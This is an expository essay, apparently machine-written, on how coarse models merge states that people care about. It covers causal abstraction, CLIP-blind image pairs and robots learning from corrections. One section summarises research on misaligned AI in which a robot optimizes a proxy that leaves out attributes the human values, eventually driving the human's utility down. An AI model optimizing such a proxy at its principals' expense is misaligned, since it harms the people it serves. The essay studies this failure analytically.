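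Some researchers still consider raising HDL promising. *Comparative Effectiveness of Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors on Lipid Profiles* (2025), for example, measures what the drugs do to blood lipids, but connects this to heart disease through the same observational link that the trials and genetic studies have undermined. Another trial, PREVAIL, is testing the CETP inhibitor obicetrapib in more than 9,500 patients and was still running when Brazil's guideline on blood lipids, the *Diretriz Brasileira de Dislipidemias e Prevenção da Aterosclerose* (2025), appeared. Since obicetrapib also lowers LDL, a good result would not show that the extra HDL had helped.

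Total cholesterol remains ambiguous even if HDL has no effect on a patient's risk, because a higher total could come from HDL or from LDL, which does raise risk. Doctors have responded by using more specific measures. The American *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, by Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026), sets treatment goals for LDL cholesterol and for non-HDL cholesterol, which is the total minus HDL.

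HDL may need to be divided further, because it is itself a mixture. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, a 2025 review, suggests that the trials may have failed because the drugs raised the amount of HDL cholesterol without improving the mix of HDL particles. CETP inhibitors, for example, can increase a type of particle associated with higher risk. If this explanation is right, "raise HDL" is also an ambiguous manipulation.

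### Turning a coarse action into a lottery

Researchers who simplify causal models usually rule out ambiguity by assumption. In a structural causal model, a function f computes each variable from its causes and from background factors u that the model does not explain. Let τ be the map from detailed states to coarse ones. The *abstract invariance condition* requires merged states to have the same coarse effects:

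if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)), for every u and for the function of every coarse variable.

The condition must hold for every u, so matching probabilities are not enough. Two drugs that each cure half of all patients would violate it if they cured different halves. Causal feature learning merges causes by a looser rule that compares only the probabilities of their effects.

The condition also concerns only how states affect everything else in the model. A person can strongly prefer one of two states with identical effects, and a model that satisfies the condition can still merge them.

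In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out that researchers can rarely verify the condition, because they would need the true detailed model. Any compression of the data violates the condition if the lost information affects something downstream. They therefore propose *projected abstractions*, coarse models that remain well defined when the condition fails.

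The main example involves two insurers and three insurance plans. A data scientist records only whether each plan is cheap or expensive, which merges a good cheap plan with a bad cheap one.

| Plan | Coarse label | Chance that a claim is approved | Share of first insurer's plans | Share of second insurer's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | cheap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
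| 3 | expensive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coarse label "cheap" violates the condition, since plans 1 and 2 have very different effects on approval. Xia and Bareinboim build the coarse model as follows:

1. Divide the plan variable into a visible part, "cheap" or "expensive", and a hidden part that records which cheap plan it is. The two parts together identify the plan.
2. Give the hidden part the odds found among existing customers, separately for each insurer. The first insurer's cheap plans are plan 1 with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. For the second insurer the probability is 0.2.
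3. Let approval depend on both parts, so that it works just as it did in the detailed model.
4. Interpret the action "choose a cheap plan" as a lottery, which draws plan 1 or plan 2 with the odds from step 2 and then applies that plan.

A cheap plan then has an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, if it comes from the first insurer, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26, if it comes from the second. This is Jeffrey's averaging rule with a separate split for each insurer.

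The choice of lottery is a convention, and Xia and Bareinboim consider several alternatives. They reject fixed 50:50 odds because one plan may be far more common than the other. They also reject the lowest and highest possible readings as "somewhat arbitrary and extreme". The lowest counts only claims that would succeed under both cheap plans, and the highest counts claims that would succeed under at least one. If the two plans' decisions are independent, the lowest reading is 0.09 and the highest is 0.91.

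It would be more natural to assign each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway, but this doesn't determine which cheap plan to assign to people who would have bought the expensive one. It also relies on information that nobody can normally observe after an intervention. Xia and Bareinboim accept that a different lottery may suit some purposes better.

### Why the insurer now needs an arrow to approval

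In the detailed model, the insurer influences which plan a customer has, and the plan determines the chance of approval, so the causal diagram is a chain from insurer to plan to approval. If you already know the plan, knowing the insurer doesn't help you predict approval.

In the coarse model, "cheap" doesn't identify the plan, so the insurer's name becomes useful evidence. A diagram without an arrow from insurer to approval implies that cheap plans from both insurers have the same approval rate. With equal numbers of customers, this shared rate would be 0.5, which is wrong by 0.24 for both insurers. The new arrow represents information that the plan variable used to carry, and doesn't mean that insurers interfere with claims.

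*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* gives a rule for a chain from A to B to C. After values of B are merged, the chain generally remains valid only if the merged values have the same effect on C or the proportions in which they occur don't depend on A. The insurance example meets neither condition. If both insurers sold the two cheap plans in a 4:1 ratio, the second condition would hold and the old diagram would still be valid.

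Suppose the data record each customer's hospital rather than the insurer, and people choose hospitals that their insurer covers. The hospital doesn't cause anyone to have a particular plan, but it's still evidence about which cheap plan they have, so Xia and Bareinboim add links that represent a hidden common cause instead of direct arrows. They prove that their rules add exactly the links a coarse model needs. But with more links in the diagram, the available data may no longer determine some causal effects.

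To get a single approval rate for cheap plans across both insurers, 0.74 and 0.26 must be weighted by each insurer's share of customers. Here the paper is inconsistent. The example gives the first insurer a share of 0.5, which makes the overall rate 0.5, but a later calculation uses 0.7:

0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596.

An appendix restates the example with a share of 0.7 but gives the two cheap plans equal odds overall, which is correct only when the share is 0.5. With 0.7, the odds are 0.62 to 0.38. These slips don't affect the method, but they show that the overall rate for "cheap plans" can change by almost 0.1 when customers move between insurers, even if every plan stays the same.

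### What the theorem guarantees and what the image experiments found

Xia and Bareinboim's Theorem 1 is about an algorithm that builds a coarse model from a detailed model and a list of what to merge. The theorem guarantees that the two models agree on every question posed in coarse terms, including questions about what people would observe, what an intervention would do and what would have happened if things had been different.

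The guarantee depends on treating each coarse action as a lottery. If the lottery's odds apply, the guarantee ensures that "choose a cheap plan from the first insurer" gets the answer 0.74, but that answer may be wrong for a customer who ends up with plan 2.

The algorithm also needs the full detailed model, which is rarely available. Without it, researchers can apply standard methods to the coarse diagram, with its extra links, to check whether their data determine an answer. They still need to know the diagram and which of its variables violate the condition.

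Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow with neural networks trained on colored pictures of handwritten digits. Odd digits were red 90% of the time, and even digits were blue 90% of the time. Blue pictures were light 70% of the time and red ones 30% of the time. Each picture had a label naming its color, which was wrong 10% of the time. The coarse model recorded only whether a picture was light or dark. The networks had to estimate how often a picture of a 0 would be labeled "red" if someone made it light.

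Given the probabilities in this set-up, the right answer is about 0.136. A model without an arrow from digit to label must give the same answer for every digit, and the pooled figure is 0.34. In ten trials, the error of the network with the arrow shrank as data increased, while the network without it still failed to learn the right answer. A third network, which used the full pictures, also improved but was less accurate than the coarse network with the arrow. Merging therefore made learning easier, as long as the diagram included the extra arrow.

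A second experiment generated pictures of the ten digits. Each digit had its own color nine times in ten, so zeros were usually red and fives were usually cyan. A program that modeled the causes correctly would produce red zeros when asked for typical zeros, zeros of every color when someone intervened to set the digit to 0, and cyan zeros when asked how pictures of fives would have looked with a 0 instead.

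Xia and Bareinboim's earlier method could do this reasonably well when it summarized each picture in 16 numbers, but not when the summary was a single binary digit. The new method, which samples the missing detail from the lottery, succeeded with one binary digit. As the summary grew from 1 to 256 binary digits, the old method's pictures improved gradually, while the new method's were good at every size.

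This result concerns how realistic the pictures look, not whether they recover the lost information. In Xia and Bareinboim's example, a full picture requires 100 bits of information and the summary holds 10, so the program invents the other 90. Someone who needs to know which of two merged states is the true one may be worse off with a convincing guess than with a blurred picture, because the blur at least shows that something is missing.

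### When the agent's own search changes the odds

The odds in the lottery come from customers who chose their plans before the agent arrived. If the agent chooses plans differently, those odds can be wrong. Xia and Bareinboim do not consider this case, so the following calculation extends their example.

Suppose an agent buys insurance for a client from the first insurer. Its model has only the categories "cheap" and "expensive", but its purchasing software compares prices and takes the lowest. Plan 2 always costs slightly less than plan 1. If four in five of the insurer's cheap offers are plan 1 and the agent compares n of them, it ends up with plan 1 only if all n are plan 1, which has probability 0.8ⁿ.

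| Cheap offers compared | Chance of getting the good plan | True approval rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The harder the agent looks for a bargain, the worse its client's insurance gets, while the model's prediction stays the same. In the smoking example, a new treatment changed the split between early and late death. Here the agent's own search changes the split, even though no new product has appeared.

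The lottery's definition allows for this in principle, because the odds depend on whatever influences the choice of plan. If the diagram included the purchasing software as a variable, the model could have separate odds for plans bought that way. But someone has to realize that the software matters, and data from earlier customers contain no information about it.

The agent could also learn from experience. The probability of three refused claims in a row is about 0.02 if the approval rate is 0.74, and 0.73 if the agent always buys plan 2. A few claims would expose the problem, but only after the client had paid for those claims.

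*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a more general version of this failure. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy that counts only some of them. Two states that differ only in an omitted attribute get the same proxy score, so the proxy in effect merges them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then about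 14.1, so a service that began at 18 would have lost value despite reaching the highest possible proxy score. In their simulation, the human eventually ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the proxy included.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes the human's utility down to any level one cares to name, however low:

- The human's utility and the proxy are continuous, and each rises whenever an attribute it counts rises.
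- All the attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- For every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot keeps optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.

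The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, some proxy can be optimized in a way that keeps returning the human to an acceptable level of utility. A sufficient condition is that, as an attribute grows, the human cares less and less about it relative to the resources it requires.

The insurance example meets only some of these conditions. The approval rate can't fall below 0.1, so the client's loss is limited. Competition for resources is plausible but not certain. If plan 2 is cheaper because it pays fewer claims, a search for low prices will select it. But the same search would help the client if plan 1 were cheaper, perhaps because its company had lower office costs. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that every attribute competes with every other.

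Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the robot can keep the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy matches the human's utility with those attributes fixed, every increase in the proxy also increases the human's utility. This would be hard for an agent with a merged model, because it cannot deliberately preserve a difference it does not represent. The human can also keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up.

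### Averaging compared with assuming the worst

An agent that doubts its odds could ignore them and give each cell the value of its worst member. In the insurance example, the agent would then value a cheap plan at 0.1, whichever insurer sells it.

To compare the two rules, suppose the client makes one claim, which is worth 1 to them if approved and 0 if refused, and the expensive plan costs an extra 0.3. The expensive plan is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Both rules lead to the expensive plan at the second insurer, because a cheap plan there is worth only 0.26 on average, but they lead to different choices at the first insurer.

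| Rule | Choice at the first insurer | Value if the learned odds hold | Value if the agent always gets plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | cheap | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Worst case | expensive | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The cautious rule does 0.14 worse than averaging when the learned odds are right and 0.50 better when the agent's search has made them wrong. Averaging is therefore better if the chance that the search has made the odds wrong is below about 22 percent.

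The worst-case rule gives up more value as the price gap between the plans widens. If the expensive plan cost an extra 0.79, the rule would still choose it, for a value of 0.11, which is 0.63 less than the value of a cheap plan at the learned odds.

In a coarse model, many cells contain at least one terrible state, so a worst-case rule can reject almost everything. On the ward from the first section, the rule would treat every motionless patient as dead. With 100 patients, it would call a nurse to 50 of them, 45 of whom would be asleep.

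Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this. If the human wants the best guaranteed outcome and knows only that the robot will increase its proxy, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. They call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". Their remedies avoid it by assuming either that the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant or that it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly.

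A less drastic rule would assume the worst only within a plausible range of odds. With the expensive plan worth 0.6, a cheap plan is the better purchase as long as the chance of getting plan 1 is above 0.625. The learned chance is 0.8, which leaves some room for error. An agent that compares two offers still has a 0.64 chance of getting plan 1, but one that compares three has only a 0.51 chance and should buy the expensive plan. However, someone has to set the range, and a designer who didn't know that plan 2 was cheaper would have little reason to make it wide enough.

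The agent could also protect the odds by searching less. If it takes a cheap offer at random instead of the cheapest one, it gets plan 1 four times in five, as the model predicts. The client gives up the small saving from comparing prices and keeps the approval rate of 0.74.

None of these rules can find a good option that the model has merged with a bad one, unless the agent can ask someone which is which. In Spirtes and Scheines's figures, 73 percent of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL, so their average risk is 0.61. A doctor who averages would reject any drug that sets total cholesterol to medium, because 0.61 is worse than the population's risk of 0.48. A doctor who assumes the worst would reject it because the risk might be 0.8. Both would therefore reject a drug that works through HDL and cuts the risk to 0.1. A doctor who measured HDL and LDL separately could safely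 prescribe that drug.

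## Images that a vision model encodes almost identically

A doctor can order separate tests for LDL and HDL because laboratories can tell them apart. An AI that works from photographs can only tell two pictures apart if its *image encoder* does. The encoder is a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding or code, and the rest of the system receives only that code. If two pictures get exactly the same code, they are in the same cell, and nothing later in the system can separate them.

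One widely used encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on pictures and captions from the web. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Both produce codes of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a caption. It does this with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two codes u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

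The result is 1 if the codes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts both networks to make each picture's code more similar to its own caption's code and less similar to the other captions' codes.

If one caption in the batch is "a dog on a beach", CLIP can match it to the right picture using a code that records a dog and a beach. The code doesn't have to record which way the dog is facing, because the caption also fits the mirror image. Training therefore rewards only the details that help pick out the right caption, and people leave most of what they see out of their captions. *Substance or Style* (2023) found a pattern that fits this account. A classifier working from CLIP's codes recognized 86 percent of pictures with an altered artistic style, even when the style was new to it. It did worse on motion blur,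 perhaps because blur is hard to connect with words.

### How researchers found the pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues searched two large image collections for pictures that CLIP fails to tell apart. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. The method extends *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023), in which Tong, Jones and Steinhardt collected "erroneous agreements", pairs of captions with similar codes but different meanings.

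Tong and colleagues used 150 of the CLIP-blind pairs to build a benchmark of 300 questions called MMVP. For each pair, they wrote a simple question about a detail that CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog is facing left or right or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. In late 2023 they tested multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, on these questions. A model got a point only if it was right about both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

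Four volunteers answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly, which means they got at least 91 percent of the pairs right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, got 38.7 percent of the pairs right. Google's Gemini was the only other model to score above 25 percent. Swapping the order of the answers or relabeling them changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points, so the question format probably doesn't explain its low score.

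Merging produces a score below chance because a model that cannot tell two pictures apart gives the same answer for both. One answer is right and the other is wrong, so the model answers half the questions correctly but never gets both questions in a pair right.

### When a visual difference matters to someone

Most people have no preference between a dog that faces left and one that faces right, so an encoder that merges the two loses nothing they care about. Tong and colleagues chose differences that were easy to see, and they did not ask the volunteers which of the two pictured situations they would prefer.

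The same kinds of difference can matter a lot in other pictures. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort their questions into nine kinds, then tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs of pictures of each kind, asking each encoder to match the two pictures in a pair with two descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the original CLIP and the largest encoder, which has about 12 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), got right. The examples in the table are invented to show where each kind of difference would be value-relevant.

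| Kind of difference | Example where it would matter | Original CLIP | Largest encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | A car driving with the traffic or against it | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Presence of a feature | A saw with or without its guard | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | A dry floor or a wet one | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| Quantity | Two children in a pool or three | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation | A cloth beside a stove or on it | 13.3 | 26.7 |
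| Color | A red signal or a green one | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structure | A sound ladder or a cracked one | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Text | A label that reads "5 mg" or "50 mg" | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint | A cliff seen from its foot or from its edge | 13.3 | 33.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more training data helped with only two of the nine kinds, color and state. Each pair counts for 6.7 points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

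Other faults are closer to what people care about. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) lists 14 in CLIP's image codes, including a failure to capture facial expressions and a tendency to confuse movement with stillness. On the ward from the first section, a camera with these faults might give a patient grimacing in pain almost the same code as a patient at ease.

CLIP-blind pairs show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt collected 33,922 erroneous agreements from 157,351 sentences, which is only about three in every million possible pairs. The search for CLIP-blind pairs also misses any two pictures that DINOv2, the second encoder, merges as CLIP does, however much the difference matters to someone.

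### Adding the missing detail

Tong and colleagues suspected that language models inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Across the nine kinds of difference, the scores of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, had a correlation of 0.87 with CLIP's own. For GPT-4V the correlation was only 0.31. The correlation alone does not show that the encoder is the cause, because there are only nine data points and some kinds of question may be harder for any system.

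A more direct test is to change the encoder. The researchers gave LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, information from DINOv2 as well as CLIP. This is a form of refinement. In their first method, each number in the combined code was a weighted sum of one number from CLIP and one from DINOv2.

| Weight on DINOv2 | MMVP score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
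| 0.5 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 0.75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Visual accuracy more than tripled at a weight of 0.75, but the model became worse at following instructions. A likely reason is that CLIP's codes already correspond to words, while DINOv2 learned without any. Adding the two codes is also a kind of merge, because different pairs of numbers can have the same sum.

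The second method, interleaving, keeps the numbers separate. Each encoder's output passes through its own adapter, a small network that converts it into a form the language model can use. The language model then receives the two sets of features alternately, in the order of their positions in the picture. This raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5 to 16.7 and its instruction-following score slightly, from 81.8 to 82.8. A higher-resolution version that gave the language model even more visual input, all from CLIP, scored only 6.0 on MMVP, so the doubling of visual input under interleaving doesn't explain the gain.

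With the stronger LLaVA-1.5, interleaving at the same resolution doubled the visual input and raised the MMVP score from 24.7 to 31.3 percent. Some losses returned, with instruction-following falling from 84.7 to 81.8 and accuracy on questions about text in pictures falling from 61.3 to 58.7. The new MMVP score is still not far above chance, so the second encoder supplied only part of what the task required.

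Later methods repair CLIP itself instead of adding a second encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, start from unCLIP, a program that draws a picture from a CLIP code. If a dog faces left in the original and right in the redrawn picture, the code probably did not specify the direction. The researchers keep the drawing program fixed and adjust the encoder so that its codes lead to more faithful pictures. Their aim is to increase the information that the code E(x) carries about a picture x:

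I(x; E(x)) = H(x) − H(x | E(x)).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The encoder can't change H(x), the variety of pictures in the world, so it has to reduce H(x | E(x)), the uncertainty about the picture that remains once its code is known. H(x | E(x)) measures the uncertainty of the split within a cell.

The repair raised CLIP's average on the test with nine kinds of difference from 19.3 to 32.6 percent. *GenHancer* (Ma et al., 2025) used a related method and reached 31.9 percent. With the un²CLIP encoder, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7 to 31.3 on MMVP and from 66.8 to 68.4 on a set of science questions. Interleaving had reached the same MMVP score, but it required a second encoder. un²CLIP requires a drawing program already trained for the encoder being repaired.

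The repair raised the average score but lowered the score on orientation and direction, where the original CLIP got two of the 15 pairs right and the repaired version got none. In a higher-resolution version of CLIP, the repair improved the same score from none to one, so the drop may be due to chance. But the method does not protect any particular distinction. It reduces uncertainty about pictures in general, and a detail that matters to someone may account for very little of that uncertainty. When a person knows which distinction is missing, teaching it to the model directly may be a better use of effort.

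Li, Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the drawing program together with the encoder. The redrawn pictures became slightly more faithful, but the score on the nine kinds of difference was 27.4, lower than when the drawing program stayed fixed. Updating both had moved the picture codes away from the text codes that CLIP compares them with, so a code can contain more detail and still be less useful to the rest of the system.

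### Destroyed or unread

If a vision model gives two pictures the same code, the information about how they differ is lost. If the codes differ but the rest of the system responds to them in the same way, that information is present but unused. The codes of a CLIP-blind pair have a similarity above 0.95 but not exactly 1, so they may still contain the difference.

A linear readout multiplies each number in an image's code by a weight and adds up the results, so its outputs for two codes differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the codes. If every code is scaled to length 1, two codes with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, and two with a similarity of 0.6 are about 0.89 apart. To produce the same gap in output, the readout may therefore need weights 2.8 times as large for the closer pair, which would also magnify irrelevant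 variation. The difference between two similar codes is thus harder to read, but not impossible to read. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* likewise concludes that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign that CLIP's image codes are poorly arranged.

Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested this objection in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with the weights unchanged. They used What'sUp, a benchmark by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) with photographs of the same objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. People score 99 percent on Kamath and colleagues' tests. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP matched both photographs with the right captions 1.9 percent of the time, while LLaVA-1.5 did so 93.2 percent of the time. CLIP's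 accuracy on single photographs was 49.0 percent, which implies that it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94 percent of pairs. The encoder had encoded the difference, but CLIP's method of comparing pictures with captions did not use it.

The explanation is that the systems use different parts of the encoder's output. The encoder divides a picture into 576 patches and produces a code for each, plus a summary code for the whole picture. CLIP compares only the summary with the caption, and Tong and colleagues had also measured similarity between summaries. LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch codes. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA-1.5 to use only the summary, it scored 8.7 percent on the same left-right pairs. A version they retrained in the same way with the patch codes scored 68.9 percent. The summary has either lost the left-right difference or holds it in a form that this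 training could not recover.

A single code per picture can be enough if the prompt specifies what to encode. Li, Koh and Du converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one code per picture, as CLIP does. When the prompt asked whether one object was to the left or right of the other, the encoder matched 95.1 percent of the pairs. When the prompt only asked it to represent the picture, the score was 0. The pragmatic version of causal feature learning also needs to be given what matters in advance, in its case the person's utilities, to determine what to merge. If an agent stores only general-purpose summaries and learns later what its user cares about, those summaries may lack the relevant detail.

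Li, Koh and Du trained CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the encoder frozen, and added wrong captions that swapped left and right, yet its score on the left-right pairs fell to 1.0 percent. However, the caption-matching method does not rule out learning the distinction. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) used it to train small encoders from scratch on artificial one-dimensional scenes of one or two objects, and the encoders learned to tell left from right. A greater variety of objects helped them generalize more than a greater variety of layouts did. Photographs are far more complicated, so it is unclear how much of this applies to CLIP.

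The objection is weaker for the CLIP-blind pairs. By Li, Koh and Du's scoring method, CLIP got 14.0 percent of the MMVP pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0 percent, both far below the volunteers. Part of the remaining gap also comes from LLaVA-1.5 failing to use information that is in the encoding. When the researchers changed how it chose its words to give the picture more influence on the answer, its score rose by about 6 points, roughly as much as with interleaving. They studied only one CLIP encoder and models built on it, and they chose the wording of some prompts to get the best results.

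The gap between the information in an encoder's output and the full model's answers is even wider for orientation. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated photographs in steps of one degree and trained linear readouts to recover the angle from the encoder's output. For a photograph of a dog, the average error was 0.67 degrees with LLaVA-OneVision's encoder and 1.30 degrees with Qwen2.5-VL's. When they asked the full models how far the dog picture had been rotated, LLaVA-OneVision output "90 degrees" for 149 of the 180 versions and Qwen2.5-VL for 142.

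The encoders may still lack a general measure of orientation. Each readout was trained on 80 percent of a scene's rotations and tested on the other 20 percent, so it could rely on pictures only a degree or two away. In tests with an object pasted onto a background, rotating the background made the estimates nearly random. The orientation information is also spread across many numbers. Gopinath and colleagues had to replace at least 540,000 of the roughly 3.4 million numbers in LLaVA-OneVision's encoding of an image to make the readout mistake one angle for another. They suggest that this spread may be why the language model fails to use the information, but they have not shown it.

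In one theoretical case, the information is destroyed. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) examines what codes would satisfy everything people expect of CLIP. One requirement is that the codes for a red car and a black car be more similar than the codes for a car and some other object. The code for an object with an attribute is then the object's own code plus a small shift. The paper proves that the ideal code for a picture of two such objects is the same regardless of which object has which attribute, so a full syringe beside an empty vial would get the same code as an empty syringe beside a full vial. The proof concerns an idealized summary code, so it does not show that real encoders lose the difference, and it does not apply to a system that reads the patches separately.

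For the person who depends on the system, it makes no immediate difference whether the information is destroyed or unread, because an agent that plans only with the summary code treats two pictures alike even if the patch codes separate them perfectly. If the information is unread, a better readout can fix the problem without changing the encoder. If it is destroyed, the system needs a different encoder or another sensor, and until it has one it can only estimate the probabilities of what the picture shows or ask someone. Showing that information is present is also easier than showing that it is missing. One successful readout on new pictures proves that the code contains the difference, while a failed readout may only mean that nobody has found the right method. A similar problem arises in language models when information they encode does not affect their output.

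### Leading models in late 2026

The models that Tong and colleagues tested are three years old, and current ones are far better at simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, some with pictures and some with only text. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, a difference that would matter to anyone about to hand a mug to a child.

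The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and measured how often a model was consistently right across variants and repeated attempts. On this stricter measure, the five best averaged 85.8 percent and the top model reached 92.4 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

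The models seem to read the relevant detail unreliably rather than miss it every time. Each of the five models succeeded at least once in every family, which would be unlikely if its encoder had destroyed that detail, although a lucky guess is possible. Scattered mistakes could also explain the size of the drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it would get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time.

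A harder test found more persistent failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items covering 21 visual abilities. Eight models attempted each item three times, and all eight failed 461 items, or 16 percent, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which the researchers added afterwards, ranked first outright in 11 of the abilities but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on color perception. Failures that many models share are better evidence of a common limitation than one model's errors, but they do not show whether the encoders lost the detail or the models failed to use it. Researchers would need access to each model's internal codes to find out, which is why Gopinath and colleagues tested only open models.

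## Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

The owner of a household robot can see what it does and push its arm out of the way, but can't inspect its internal codes. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. It describes each possible path by a few *features*, such as the path's length and its height above the table. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to score the path, and takes the path with the lowest score. If that path passes over an open laptop, the owner may push the arm to one side.

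None of the robot's features involves the laptop. The robot rates two paths of the same length and height equally even if only one carries coffee over the keyboard, so its features merge a safe path with a risky one. If the robot treats every push as information about its existing weights, it will learn something false from this push, perhaps that the owner likes long paths.

### Noticing that no feature explains a push

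Programs that learn from people usually assume that some weighting of their features is correct and look for the likeliest one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, also estimate how well even the best weighting explains what the person did. When a person guides the arm along a whole path, the estimate uses this formula:

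P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / the sum of exp(−β × cost under θ) over all possible paths.

Here θ is the list of weights, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the costs. At β = 0 the person picks a path at random, and at a high β they nearly always pick the lowest-cost path. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ and use it as a measure of the robot's confidence. They also fix the overall size of θ, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same probabilities.

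In an invented example, the arm has three possible paths. The direct path has length 1 and height 3, the low path has length 3 and height 1, and the detour has length 3 and height 3. Only the detour avoids the laptop. The table gives the highest probability that any set of nonnegative weights can assign to the path the person shows.

| β | Person shows the direct path | Person shows the detour |
|---|---|---|
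| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.007 |

A person who cares only about length would choose the direct path, so a high β fits that choice well. The detour is as long as the low path and as high as the direct one, so no weighting makes it the best path. If the person takes the detour, the robot's best fit is β = 0, which treats the choice as random. If the best-fitting β is below a chosen threshold for every weighting, the robot can stop and ask what it is missing.

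A push gives less information than a full path, and the robot has to interpret it while moving. For this case, Bobu and colleagues derive a quicker estimate:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push (7 for an arm with seven joints), and λ measures how much people dislike effort. In an example with λ = 1, a seven-joint robot arm has height as its only feature. If someone pushes almost straight down with strength 5, and a push of strength 4.9 would have lowered the arm as much, β is about 3.5. If they push mostly sideways with strength 5, and a push of strength 1 would have lowered the arm as much, β is about 0.15. Most of the second push did not affect the arm's height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

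The researchers tested the first formula with 12 people and a real seven-joint robot arm. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people showed it how to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weighting. When they showed it how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance it had no feature for, confidence was low for every weighting.

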